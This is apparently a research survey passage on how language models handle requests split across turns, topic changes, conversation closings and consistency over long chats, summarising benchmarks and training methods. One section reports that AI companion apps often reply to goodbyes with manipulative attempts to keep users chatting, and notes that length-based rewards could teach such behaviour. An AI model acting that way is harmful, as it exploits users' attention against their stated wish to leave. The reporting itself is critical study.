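In the split form, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the entire instruction and gave whichever piece best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked how fast Jay works would probably find out. Nobody told the tested model that the request would be incomplete at first. A program checked each of its answers, and the conversation ended when one was right or no pieces were left. The model's score was that of its best attempt, so it got several chances in the split form but only one with a single prompt.

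### How far scores fell

Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each form of each instruction, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower in the split form than with the whole instruction. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 90 with the whole instruction would score about 55 with the split one. Averaging the published scores over the models gives these figures for each task:

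| Task | Whole | List | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Tool calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The rewording did cost something in database queries, but only 7 of the 52 points lost.

Every model did worse, with average drops between 34% and 50%. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had no advantage.

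Spreading a task over several turns doesn't by itself hurt a model's performance. When the researchers split a document for translation and gave two more sentences per turn, neither of the two models they tested did worse. A model can translate each new piece and add it to its earlier translation, whereas in the snowball problem one late detail changes the whole answer.

To see what kind of drop this was, Laban and colleagues measured two things over a model's ten runs on an instruction. If $S$ is the set of ten scores, aptitude and unreliability are

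$$A = \text{90th percentile of } S, \qquad U = \text{90th percentile of } S - \text{10th percentile of } S.$$

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does when a run goes well, and unreliability is the gap between its scores in good and bad runs. When instructions were split up instead of given whole, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 83 in good runs and 70 in bad ones with whole instructions, but 71 and 20 with split ones.

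The definition of aptitude is generous, so the scores don't establish that the models kept nearly all of their ability. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, a model gets full aptitude for an instruction that it solves in only two of ten runs. A model that goes from ten successes to five loses no aptitude, while its unreliability on that instruction goes from 0 to 100. The figures show that models can often put a split request together, but not that a typical user will see it happen.

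Making the models less random didn't help much when instructions were split. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 18 points to 3 with whole instructions but stayed at about 30 with split ones, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Models can still vary in their replies to the same input at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

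### Answering early and building on the answer

Models often answer before they have enough information. In most of the tasks, they attempted a full answer in their first reply, and the timing varied enough to compare only in programming and mathematics. In those two tasks, scores averaged 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth.

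An early wrong answer does no harm by itself, because the model can answer again after every new piece. Any harm must come from its effect on later answers. But the comparison is only a correlation, and some of the instructions that invite an early answer may be harder.

Better evidence comes from a variant in which the user, after giving the last piece, told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and repeated all the pieces as a list. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% with split instructions, 77% with this reminder, and 91% with the list alone in a new chat. With the reminder, the model had the same list as in the new chat, plus its earlier chances to answer correctly, so it should have scored at least as high. Something in the earlier conversation evidently lowered its score.

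The model's own earlier replies are the most likely cause of failure when a request arrives in pieces. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on split instructions with only the user's messages in the history. Its accuracy was 25 points higher in mathematics and 58 points higher in programming than with the full history. A typical user would see smaller gains, because the test used the instructions that the model most often failed with the full history.

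Laban and colleagues also found traces of old guesses in the answers. Programs, queries and summaries grew longer with each attempt. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split than when it was given whole (850 characters compared with 668). Models seem to patch their earlier answers and leave in parts the user never asked for. Long replies went with lower scores in five of the six tasks, possibly because they contain more assumptions. The exception was tool calls, where the shortest replies did worst.

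They also found that models neglected what the user had said in the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, each turn brought new documents. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

### Newer models

The newest models in that experiment date from spring 2025. In early 2026, Laban's team repeated it with GPT-5 and other models of that generation. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The 33% is a maximum in the headline, but the comparison with 39% suggests it is an average. Some models lost only 10–20% in Python programming, where progress was greatest.

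Later evidence also suggests that the problem is smaller but persists. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known claims about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. They class a claim about multi-turn instructions as weakened, meaning that more than a fifth of the original effect remains. The trouble models had finding facts in the middle of long texts has largely disappeared, so their neglect of middle turns may have faded too.

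Some models may have almost overcome the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search for documents before answering, splitting each question across several messages. Most became less accurate. Some searched less well once the question had been reworded as conversational clues, while others found the right documents but failed to use them. At least one model, however, kept nearly all of its single-prompt performance.

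### Reminders and shorter histories

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to expect. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. The model's average score rose by one point.

Repeating earlier details worked somewhat better. When the user restated all the previous pieces with every new one, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 65%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to its score when it received the whole instruction at once. The reminder at the end closed about half of the gap, but it requires knowing which message is last.

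Software can also edit the history before the model reads it. In *Agentic Context Management*, an agent chose what to keep, which closed 55% to 84% of the gap between using the full history and using only the user's messages, depending on the task. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) condensed the history automatically in the background. This narrowed the gap for 13 models and shortened ten-turn conversations by up to 72%.

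Users can do something similar by hand. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the assistant to collect everything said so far into one instruction, then pasting that instruction into a new chat. This turns a split request back into a single prompt, which the model handles better, but it doesn't improve the model's conversational skill.

### Found in Conversation

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead change the model in *Found in Conversation*. A model answers the list well and the split request badly, so they use its good answers to train it on conversations. They took school mathematics problems that were not in the test, split them by Laban and colleagues' method, and trained five published assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages.

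The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on complete conversations. Until the last piece arrives, the example replies put off answering. Early ones are general, because the model can't yet tell what is missing, while some later ones ask for a specific detail. GPT-4o-mini wrote these replies in many different styles, so that the model wouldn't just memorise a phrase, and a judge checked that any detail they asked for was really missing and necessary. The final reply is a correct answer that the model itself had given to the list. (In the few cases where it had never solved the list, the researchers used the answer supplied with the problem.)

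After this stage, models tended to put off answering even when they had everything they needed. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but it does report the effect on scores. Llama 3.1 8B solved 44.7% of split problems before training and 55.6% after the first stage, compared with 71.5% on the list.

The second stage uses two copies of the model:

1. The copy in training goes through a split conversation and writes its own replies to the early pieces.
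2. The original model, which stays fixed, reads the same pieces as a list and writes an answer.
3. At each word fragment of that answer, both copies give a probability to every possible next fragment, one having read the conversation and the other the list.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the original model's.

If $p$ is the original model's set of probabilities at one point in the answer, $q$ is that of the copy in training, and $m$ is the average of the two, the quantity to be reduced is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

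$$D(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i},$$

averaged over the whole answer. It is zero when the two copies agree. In the snowball problem, a copy that had already written "three hours" might still favour "three" at the point where the original model, having read the list, favours "five". The divergence would be large there, and training would reduce the influence of the old guess.

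Only the final answer gives a training signal in this stage. In the first stage the model learns to put off answering, and in the second it learns to answer properly after its own earlier replies.

| Model | List, before training | Split, before | Split, after | List, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 72.3% | 100% |
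| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 82.6% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 88.0% | 75% |

The share of the gap closed is the gain in the split form divided by the original difference between list and split. For Qwen, that is

$$\frac{78.7 - 58.9}{85.0 - 58.9} \approx 76\%.$$

After training, the models' scores on split problems were 92–100% of their original scores on the list. The smallest model's score on the list fell by 7.6 points, which Chen and colleagues attributed to its limited capacity. For four of the models, conversations also became up to a third shorter, because the models no longer filled their early replies with premature solutions.

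*SeDT* (2026) objects that fine-tuning of this kind requires data for each task and new training for each model or domain. Chen and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. They trained the mathematics models further on 45 to 201 examples of final answers for tool calls or database queries, which took at most six hours on one high-end processor. Llama 3.1 8B's score on split database requests rose from 31% to 62%, close to the 65% it scored on the list.

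Some of the improvement on new tasks had nothing to do with conversation. On tool calls, Phi-4 rose from 30% to 89%, far above the 67% it originally scored on the list, because the extra examples taught it the strict format the test requires. Chen and colleagues compare these results only with the untrained models' results, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would have come from the format examples alone.

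### Behaviour or ability

Chen and colleagues describe the gap as behavioural, meaning that the models already have the competence but fail to use it in conversation. Their main argument is that the same model does better when it gets the same information in one prompt.

That argument covers only part of the skill. A good score on the list shows that a model can combine the details and work out the answer, but not that it can tell when a request is complete or abandon a guess, because the list requires neither.

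The training results are more persuasive. Practice at mathematics can't explain them, since scores on the list hardly rose for any model and fell for most. The models also didn't learn the behaviour from a stronger one. Llama 3.1 8B reached 70.1% on split problems when trained on its own examples of putting off an answer, compared with 71.7% when trained on GPT-4o-mini's. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama to imitate the 8-billion one in the ordinary way lowered its score from 39.2% to 30.7%.

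On the other hand, if a model already has a competence, an instruction should sometimes bring it out, and here it mostly didn't. Chen and colleagues told the untrained models not to answer until the user had stated every value they needed. This raised the scores of OLMo 2 and Phi-4 by about seven points, but lowered those of the three smaller models by between 5 and 13. When Llama 3.1 8B had to judge at each turn whether it had enough information to answer, it scored only 4.4%. At least the small models seem bad at recognising when a request is complete, and the first stage of training may have taught them something new.

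So the claim is probably right about solving the problem, but it is less certain for knowing when to answer. Models don't reliably show the skill unprompted, and a prompt rarely brings it out, but a modest amount of training does.

That training has to include conversation. When Chen and colleagues ran the second stage with early replies from a fixed collection, Llama 3.1 8B reached only 60.0%, compared with 71.7% when it had just written those replies itself. The problems and the original model's answers were single-turn material in both cases, so a developer doesn't need recordings of real dialogue, but does need to build conversations and have the model write replies in them. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) also builds training conversations from single mathematics problems, but repeats the question with every piece, which makes the task easier because the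 model never has to recall it from an earlier turn.

None of this proves that single-turn training caused the problem. ICLR (2026), the machine-learning conference that gave Laban and colleagues' paper an award, pointed to the gap between most training data and the way people use models. That gap is a plausible cause, but both studies tested only finished assistants whose earlier training data was mixed or unknown, and neither study varied that data.

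### Whether scripted splitting exaggerates the problem

Laban and colleagues concede that splitting a request into one fact per message is unrealistic and may be adversarial. They call their experiment a stress test rather than a measurement of ordinary conversation, but they also give reasons to think that models could do worse in real conversations.

Splitting a request at all seems to matter more than how small the pieces are. In a test that divided 31 complicated instructions into two to eight pieces, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 points to 49 with just two pieces. It reached 71 points with eight, so giving more at once still helps a little.

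People also often leave out details. Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which people given a complete task description to pass on through a chat included all of it only 34% of the time. This finding doesn't show that people reveal the rest in a neat series of facts.

Real users are also less orderly than the simulated one. They misremember things, give up, and change what they want. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) changed the requirements for a program over eight turns, and the six models it tested broke previously working code in 40–73% of the tasks.

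But the simulation is also harsh because it ends the conversation after the last piece, which these replies don't address. A model that responds with one more question fails, whereas a real user would say "that's all I know". In Chen and colleagues' tests, which used the same rule, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer after the last piece in 22% of conversations. If it had solved those problems as often as it did with the list, its score would have been about 16 points higher, closing more than half of its gap. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same calculation accounts for only about 4 points of a 26-point gap. So the drop is unlikely to be an artefact, but its size depends partly on the simulated user leaving without asking for the answer.

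The fixed script also limits what we can conclude from Chen and colleagues' training, because the last piece always completed the request in both training and testing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) avoids this problem in its own test by giving all the necessary information early in 21% of conversations, so that a model can't succeed just by waiting.

Chen and colleagues tested one departure from the script, in which the simulated user stated false values and corrected them later. For example, the user said that some shoes cost $250 and afterwards that the price was $320. Their trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5% of these problems, compared with 71.0% of the same problems without the false values. The test used only 20 problems, but it suggests that the model could drop a detail when the user took it back. The user still never changed the goal or talked about anything else.

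## Changing, resuming and closing topics

Real users change their goals and talk about other things. Someone arranging a meeting with Sam Reyes may stop to ask about a spelling, return to the arrangements, and then decide to cancel the meeting. Topic management is how people change subjects, return to earlier ones, and end a conversation.

*Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) describes several of these practices. One is topic shading, in which talk drifts from one subject to another without anyone having to end the old topic. This happens often because speakers prefer to fit a new remark to the last one. For example, a user who has moved a meeting asks an assistant which room it is in, then whether the room has a screen, then how to connect a laptop to a screen.

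Speakers can also flag an abrupt change of topic, for instance by saying "by the way" before a remark that doesn't follow from what came just before. If a user who has been discussing a meeting writes "By the way, how do you spell 'liaise'?", the assistant shouldn't look for a connection between the question and the meeting.

People can return to a subject they dropped earlier. In one recording, Ken reminds the others of a discussion from before Easter "that we never finished", about why people race on the street. An assistant would do the same if it answered a spelling question and then added, "You still haven't chosen a room for the meeting."

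### Ending by agreement

Whenever one person finishes a turn, another may start, so turn-taking alone doesn't end a conversation. Someone who just falls silent seems angry or rude. People therefore close with a pair of turns, such as "bye" and "bye", in which the reply shows that the other person has understood and agrees to stop.

A goodbye without warning is abrupt, because the other person may have been waiting for a good moment to raise something. So people first say only "well" or "OK". This gives the other person a free turn to bring up anything left over, and if they just answer "OK", the closing has begun. In one conversation with an 85-page transcript, the first such offer to close comes on page 20. If a user writes "OK, I think that's it", an assistant could mention something unresolved, such as a meeting that still has no room, or say goodbye if nothing is left.

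Some conversations don't need a closing. People who share a home, an office or a car can lapse into silence and start talking again without a greeting. A chat window that stays open is similar, because the user can leave without a word and return a week later. An assistant that never says goodbye in text isn't necessarily making a mistake, but a voice call is different because someone has to hang up.

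### Following the user and taking the lead

An assistant must follow when the user changes the subject. Sometimes it must also return to an unfinished topic, say that it is changing the subject, or let the conversation end.

Single-turn data cannot teach a model to resume a topic or close a conversation, because it has no earlier topic to return to and no later turn in which to say goodbye. A reply may end with "Let me know if you need anything else", but the example does not show how to respond when the user answers, "No, that's all." A model could still have learned these skills in pretraining, from text in which people change the subject and say goodbye.

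No published comparison seems to have varied the amount of dialogue in a model's training and then measured how well the model resumes or closes topics. Researchers have tested how well finished assistants follow a topic, but have done much less work on how they resume or close one.

### Changes of subject and changes of mind

Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, published in March, gave nine models three tasks. Each task had a direct version in one prompt and a version inside a longer conversation, with about 100 examples of each, all written by GPT-5:

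- Keep an answer to five sentences. In the conversation, the user states the rule at the start, talks about other things, and finally asks a question that invites a long answer.
- Choose the right tool from six, such as weather, stocks or recipes. The conversation mixes requests for two to six of them.
- Extract the date, time and number of people for a restaurant booking. In the conversation, the user changes their mind, chats about other things or mentions other people's bookings.

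| Accuracy (direct / in conversation) | Five sentences | Right tool | Booking details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% / 89% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% / 63% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% / 24% | 100% / 93% | 96% / 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% / 33% | 100% / 98% | 92% / 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92% / 54% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 89% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% / 11% | 99% / 37% | 100% / 88% |
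| Average of all nine models | 80% / 39% | 100% / 77% | 98% / 86% |

The five-sentence task mostly tests whether a model remembers a rule. Choosing a tool is the clearest test of whether it follows a change of subject, and the commercial models had little trouble with it. The open models' scores varied widely and did not simply rise with size. Qwen3 8B scored 89% and Qwen3 32B only 47%. In a typical error, the user asks for Apple's share price and then for the weather in Paris, and the model chooses the stocks tool again.

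The number of subjects seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. Accuracy was 98% with two tools, 64% with five and 71% with six, but it did not decline steadily as conversations grew from 6 to 15 turns.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of conversation. In the tool and booking tasks, the conversations contain only user messages, so the model never has to deal with its own earlier replies. Myung's prompts also generate the direct and conversational versions separately, so the requests themselves may differ.

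One published example raises doubts about the scoring too. The user asks for a table at 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and then changes the number of people. The model answers 7 pm, which looks right, but the answer key has 6 pm, the friend's time. This may be a misprint, but people checked only a sample of the automatically generated answers.

Changes of mind seem to be hard for models even in a single prompt. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on code, databases, actions and mathematics. Spreading a task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points. When someone also proposed a change to the task, accuracy fell by a further 5.6 points if the user accepted it and 8.1 if the user rejected it. In a single prompt, the same proposals lowered accuracy by about as much, 5.7 and 7.5 points. Rejected proposals may lower accuracy more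 because the model has to ignore a detail it has just read.

Extra discussion that did not change the task still lowered scores by 4.4 points in conversation, so most of the harm from an accepted change may come from the added talk. Newer models can do much better, at least in programming, where GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

### Noticing a new topic and dropping the old one

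In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify which earlier messages are still relevant after a change of topic. They joined the openings of unrelated conversations, so they knew where each change was. Ten models had to classify whether each user message started a new topic and list the earlier messages relevant to it, which should be none if the topic had changed.

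Noticing a change and dropping the old topic were separate skills. On casual chats, GPT-4o-mini was the best of the ten models at spotting unannounced changes, with an F1 of 0.81 (missed changes and false alarms both lower this score). But it listed old messages as relevant at every change. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was almost as good, with an F1 of 0.76, and carried over old messages at only 31% of changes.

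Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on the same chats rose from 0.55 to 0.77 when the researchers added a phrase announcing the new topic. Topic changes late in a conversation were harder to spot than early ones. However, the models only labelled messages, so the test doesn't show how often an old topic would have made an actual reply worse.

### Keeping to an assigned topic

Developers sometimes want an assistant to stay on topic when the user changes the subject. An airline, for example, may want its booking assistant to discuss only flights. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea et al., 2024) presents training data for this purpose, consisting of 1,080 synthetic dialogues, each with instructions about what the assistant may discuss. The researchers inserted off-topic user messages and had the assistant answer each with a fixed apology.

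They fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model on dialogues written by GPT-4 and tested it on banking, which they had kept out of the training data.

| Share of off-topic messages turned away | Written by GPT-4 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| 43B model, before this training | 23% | 10% |
| 43B model, after this training | 99% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 53% |

The trained model still answered over 99% of on-topic messages, so it hadn't just learned to refuse. Distractions written by people were harder to recognise because they were closer to the topic. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is clearly off-topic, but a question about beaches near Miami could pass for part of the same conversation.

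The scores may overstate the improvement, because the researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry". The instructions called for the standard apology, but a model that steered the user back in its own words could be counted as a failure.

The researchers also added the dialogues to a 15-billion-parameter model's existing training mixture. Its second-turn score on MT-Bench rose by 0.3 points out of 10, slightly more than its overall score did. This suggests that training a model to stay on topic also helps it handle ordinary follow-ups, but nobody tried training on the same instructions as single-turn examples, which might have helped too.

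### Going back to unfinished business

A refusal keeps the conversation on one subject. Answering a side question and then returning to the main subject is harder, as He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found with five commercial voice agents in *Joi-Bench-Task*. Each agent began reading out a five-item report, and a simulated user interrupted to request a pause or ask a question. The agents had instructions to resume afterwards.

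On average, the agents resumed the report 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% of the time after a question. Every agent answered the question, and those that failed to resume the report usually stopped after answering. OpenAI's GPT Live 1.0 returned to the report 90% of the time after a question, while its GPT Realtime 2 never did. Each figure for a single agent comes from only 20 conversations.

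New requests displaced old ones in a similar way. When the user asked for five pieces of information and then added a sixth, the agents reported the added result in 94% of cases but all six in only 59%. Without the addition, they reported all five in 80%. If each result were independently and equally likely to be left out, a sixth result would lower that only to about 77%.

Models did better in Salimi, Ma and colleagues' *IHBench* (2026), where a user interrupts a customer-service procedure with an unrelated request. The model must deal with the request and then return to the procedure. The 27 model configurations passed 65–90% of these cases, but they had to write only the next reply, and their instructions set out the steps of the procedure.

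In *IHBench*, the performance of open-weight models declined about three times as fast as that of closed models as conversations grew longer. The researchers say this would be consistent with training on mostly short, single-turn or speech-recognition data, but they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of model size or audio ability. They also cite work by Yoon and colleagues on text assistants that return to a task after a digression.

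Users can often return to an interrupted topic themselves. *Souffleur* (2026) studied people whose voice conversations with an agent had been interrupted. In 38 of 39 conversations (33 by a stricter count), the user's first words after the interruption were about the subject they had left. But users can return only to something they know about. Someone who has heard three items of a five-item report may not know that there are two more, so the agent has to remember them.

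### Letting the user leave

In tests of assistants, the assistant often doesn't decide when the conversation ends. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the simulated user decides when the call is over, says goodbye and hangs up. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps smokers decide to quit, in which a separate classifier determines whether the conversation is over. The classifier's instructions include the warning "The end of a topic is not the end of a conversation."

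*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) let models write a set word to signal that they would prefer to leave. People treat such a one-sided exit differently from a closing that both sides agree on.

The best evidence on goodbyes comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times in each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by ignoring the goodbye or saying it was too soon to go. The rate ranged from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, so a companion built on a language model doesn't inevitably produce such replies.

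These replies keep people chatting longer. In an experiment with 1,161 people, each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, participants sent an average of 0.2 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, so they may have been easier to keep in the chat than people who wanted to leave. But enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed, and 75% of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were going.

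People expect to hear about anything left unfinished as a conversation ends, and an assistant can exploit this by saying "Before you go" just to keep them talking. The same words are appropriate when, for example, a meeting room still hasn't been booked. A test of closings therefore has to check whether something really is unfinished, as well as whether the assistant extended the conversation.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for assistants in general. It defines an engagement hook as a tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Hooks are one of nine kinds of behaviour it tests, along with others such as flattery and claims to be human. Across all nine, Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 14% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 29%, but we can infer little about goodbyes from these totals,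 and most of the checks concern a model's first reply.

A longer conversation is not always worse. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that users were relatively more likely to change the subject or leave early with an ordinary assistant than with one that asked about their circumstances. Training with a reward for whole conversations could therefore teach an assistant to ask useful questions, but if the reward favoured length itself, the assistant could also learn to prolong conversations with users who are trying to leave.

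## Staying consistent over many turns

The longer a conversation lasts, the more an assistant has to be consistent with. After forty messages about a calendar, it has rules to follow, statements of its own to stand by, and a manner that the user has got used to. Consistency therefore covers several skills:

- keeping a standing instruction, such as never booking anything before ten
- not contradicting its own earlier statements, for example by saying that Reyes's meeting has no room and later that it is in Room 4
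- keeping a character or role, either the developer's usual assistant or a part that the user has assigned, such as a strict language tutor
- applying the same values and limits late in a conversation as at its start, so that an assistant that won't reveal a colleague's salary in its first reply won't do so in its fortieth either, if nothing relevant has changed

An assistant can have some of these skills without the others. For example, it may stay polite and careful for hours but still book a meeting for nine o'clock after the user has ruled that time out.

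### Changing for a reason

A consistent assistant should still change its position when it has a good reason, and it should tell the user. If it says, "I told you Reyes was free at eleven, but he has just accepted another meeting," it contradicts its earlier statement but explains why. If it simply offered two o'clock, the user wouldn't know whether eleven was still possible. An assistant is inconsistent if it gives up a correct answer just because the user keeps pushing, which isn't a good reason to change.

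Staying consistent is harder when a user suspends an earlier instruction. Suppose the user who banned meetings before ten now writes, "I'm in Tokyo next week, so early is fine." The assistant should be willing to book nine o'clock meetings that week, but not the week after. The original rule is still in the text that the model reads, and only the later message shows that it doesn't apply for now.

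Memory alone can't solve this. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with users' preferences, where a model has to determine whether each new remark changes the preferences it has recorded, leaves them as they are, or is an exception to them. The assistant also has to distinguish the user's rules from the developer's. The user can drop their own ten o'clock rule at any time but can't cancel a limit that the developer set.

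### Why single prompts give no practice

In single-turn data, a rule appears in the same message as the request it governs. No replies or changes of subject come between them, and no later message withdraws the rule. A long prompt can put the rule far from the request, but the model still has written nothing in between.

Single-turn data contains no earlier replies that the model must stand by or correct, so training on it can't discourage contradictions between replies or teach the model how to admit a change of mind.

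Pretraining fills part of the gap, since novels and interviews include many people who keep to a character or a promise, though also many who don't. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the assistant is a fictional character whom training never coherently defines, so the model fills in the rest from pretraining and from examples that describe quite different assistants. If that is right, training on single replies shows how this character begins thousands of separate conversations but never how it behaves in the middle of a long one.

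### MultiChallenge

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, built a widely used test of these skills, with 273 conversations in four categories:

- Instruction retention: a user planning a children's film festival rules out films with a UK rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.
- Memory of user details: a user mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes for her without repeating it.
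- Versioned editing: a user revises a schedule several times, then asks for a change to an earlier version.
- Self-coherence: the assistant has said that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to wifi. The user later suggests that, now it is connected, only choosing a book remains. Most models agreed.

The tested model writes only the last reply. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about that reply, such as whether any of the desserts contains nuts. A judge model matched human graders about 94% of the time when it answered these questions, but only 36–37% of the time when it had to assess the reply from the whole conversation.

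| Passed, early 2025 | Tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | 59% | 34% | 14% |
| Memory of user details | 113 | 37% | 42% | 5% |
| Versioned editing | 41 | 24% | 39% | 17% |
| Self-coherence | 50 | 45% | 34% | 14% |
| Average of the categories | | 41% | 37% | 13% |

These scores are low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it. The average for those six could therefore hardly exceed 50%, and the scores don't show how often the models failed in ordinary use.

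Newer models do far better. In October 2026, Scale Labs, the research arm of the company that made the test, ranked GPT-6.1 Sol first with 82% and Gemini 4 Argon second with 79%. The comparison with 2025 isn't exact, because the company has since changed the judge and revised 54 of the tests. In March 2026, when the best score was 66%, Gupta and Siegel (2026) wondered in *MultiChallenge Update* whether that was a soft ceiling for current methods, but a higher score followed within weeks.

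Progress had been uneven up to that point. Gupta and Siegel report gains in instruction retention and in memory of user details, where the best model reached 82%. Self-coherence and versioned editing remained "stubbornly difficult", with a best score of 57.5% for editing.

Models improved in the two categories that depend mainly on what the user said earlier and lagged in the two that depend on what the model itself wrote. We would expect this if models get much of their training from single prompts, which contain plenty of user instructions and no earlier replies. But versioned editing may simply be harder, and evidence from finished assistants is only indirect. The newer overall scores don't show whether the gap has closed.

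Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help. In an earlier *MultiChallenge* table from Scale Labs, GPT-5.1 scored 63% with reasoning and 51% in its instant version, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% with maximum reasoning and 56% without any.

Speech is also harder than text. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) has 452 spoken conversations that test similar skills, as well as how models handle mid-sentence corrections. Gemini 4 Argon scored 58% on it, about 20 points below its score on the written test, although the two tests contain different conversations.

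### One instruction for fifty exchanges

MultiChallenge conversations average only five turns. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following instructions over fifty exchanges. They collected 1,446 instructions from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns or making every response snarky, and removed any that models tend to follow anyway or that judges couldn't agree on. A simulated user then asked everyday questions, and a judge model checked every reply against the instructions in force.

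| How the instructions arrived | Fall in accuracy, average of 11 models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Gemini was the best of the eleven models and the only one whose weights aren't public. None of the eleven is among the strongest models of late 2026.

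Accuracy falls more with three instructions, partly because a reply counts as correct only if it follows all of them. If the chance of following each instruction drops from 90% to 80%, and the chances are independent, the chance of following all three drops from 73% to 51%.

That can't explain why models did worst when instructions arrived one by one. Once the third had arrived, models followed all three less often than when they had received them together at the start, even though the last instruction was more recent. Models have similar trouble with requests that arrive in pieces.

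In another version, the user replaced the instruction every five or ten exchanges, which is close to the hard case of a cancelled rule. Each time, accuracy returned to about the level of the first exchange. Old instructions evidently don't prevent these models from following new ones.

However, the judge checked only the instructions in force. If the user replaced "avoid pronouns" with "be snarky", a model that wrote snarky replies without pronouns would pass. The test shows that models adopt new instructions, but not that they drop the old ones. It also doesn't include a partial cancellation like the one for Tokyo.

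### Drifting out of character

Researchers call a gradual departure from an assigned character "persona drift". *Attractor States* cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. A model may drift faster when talking to a copy of itself than when talking to a person, because no human is there to steer it back to its assigned character.

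How consistent a model stays seems to depend a great deal on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a pattern in three models' internal activity that corresponds to their usual assistant character, while another model played the user. In conversations about coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their normal range. They moved furthest from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave. The measure is internal, so a shift doesn't always mean the reply was bad.

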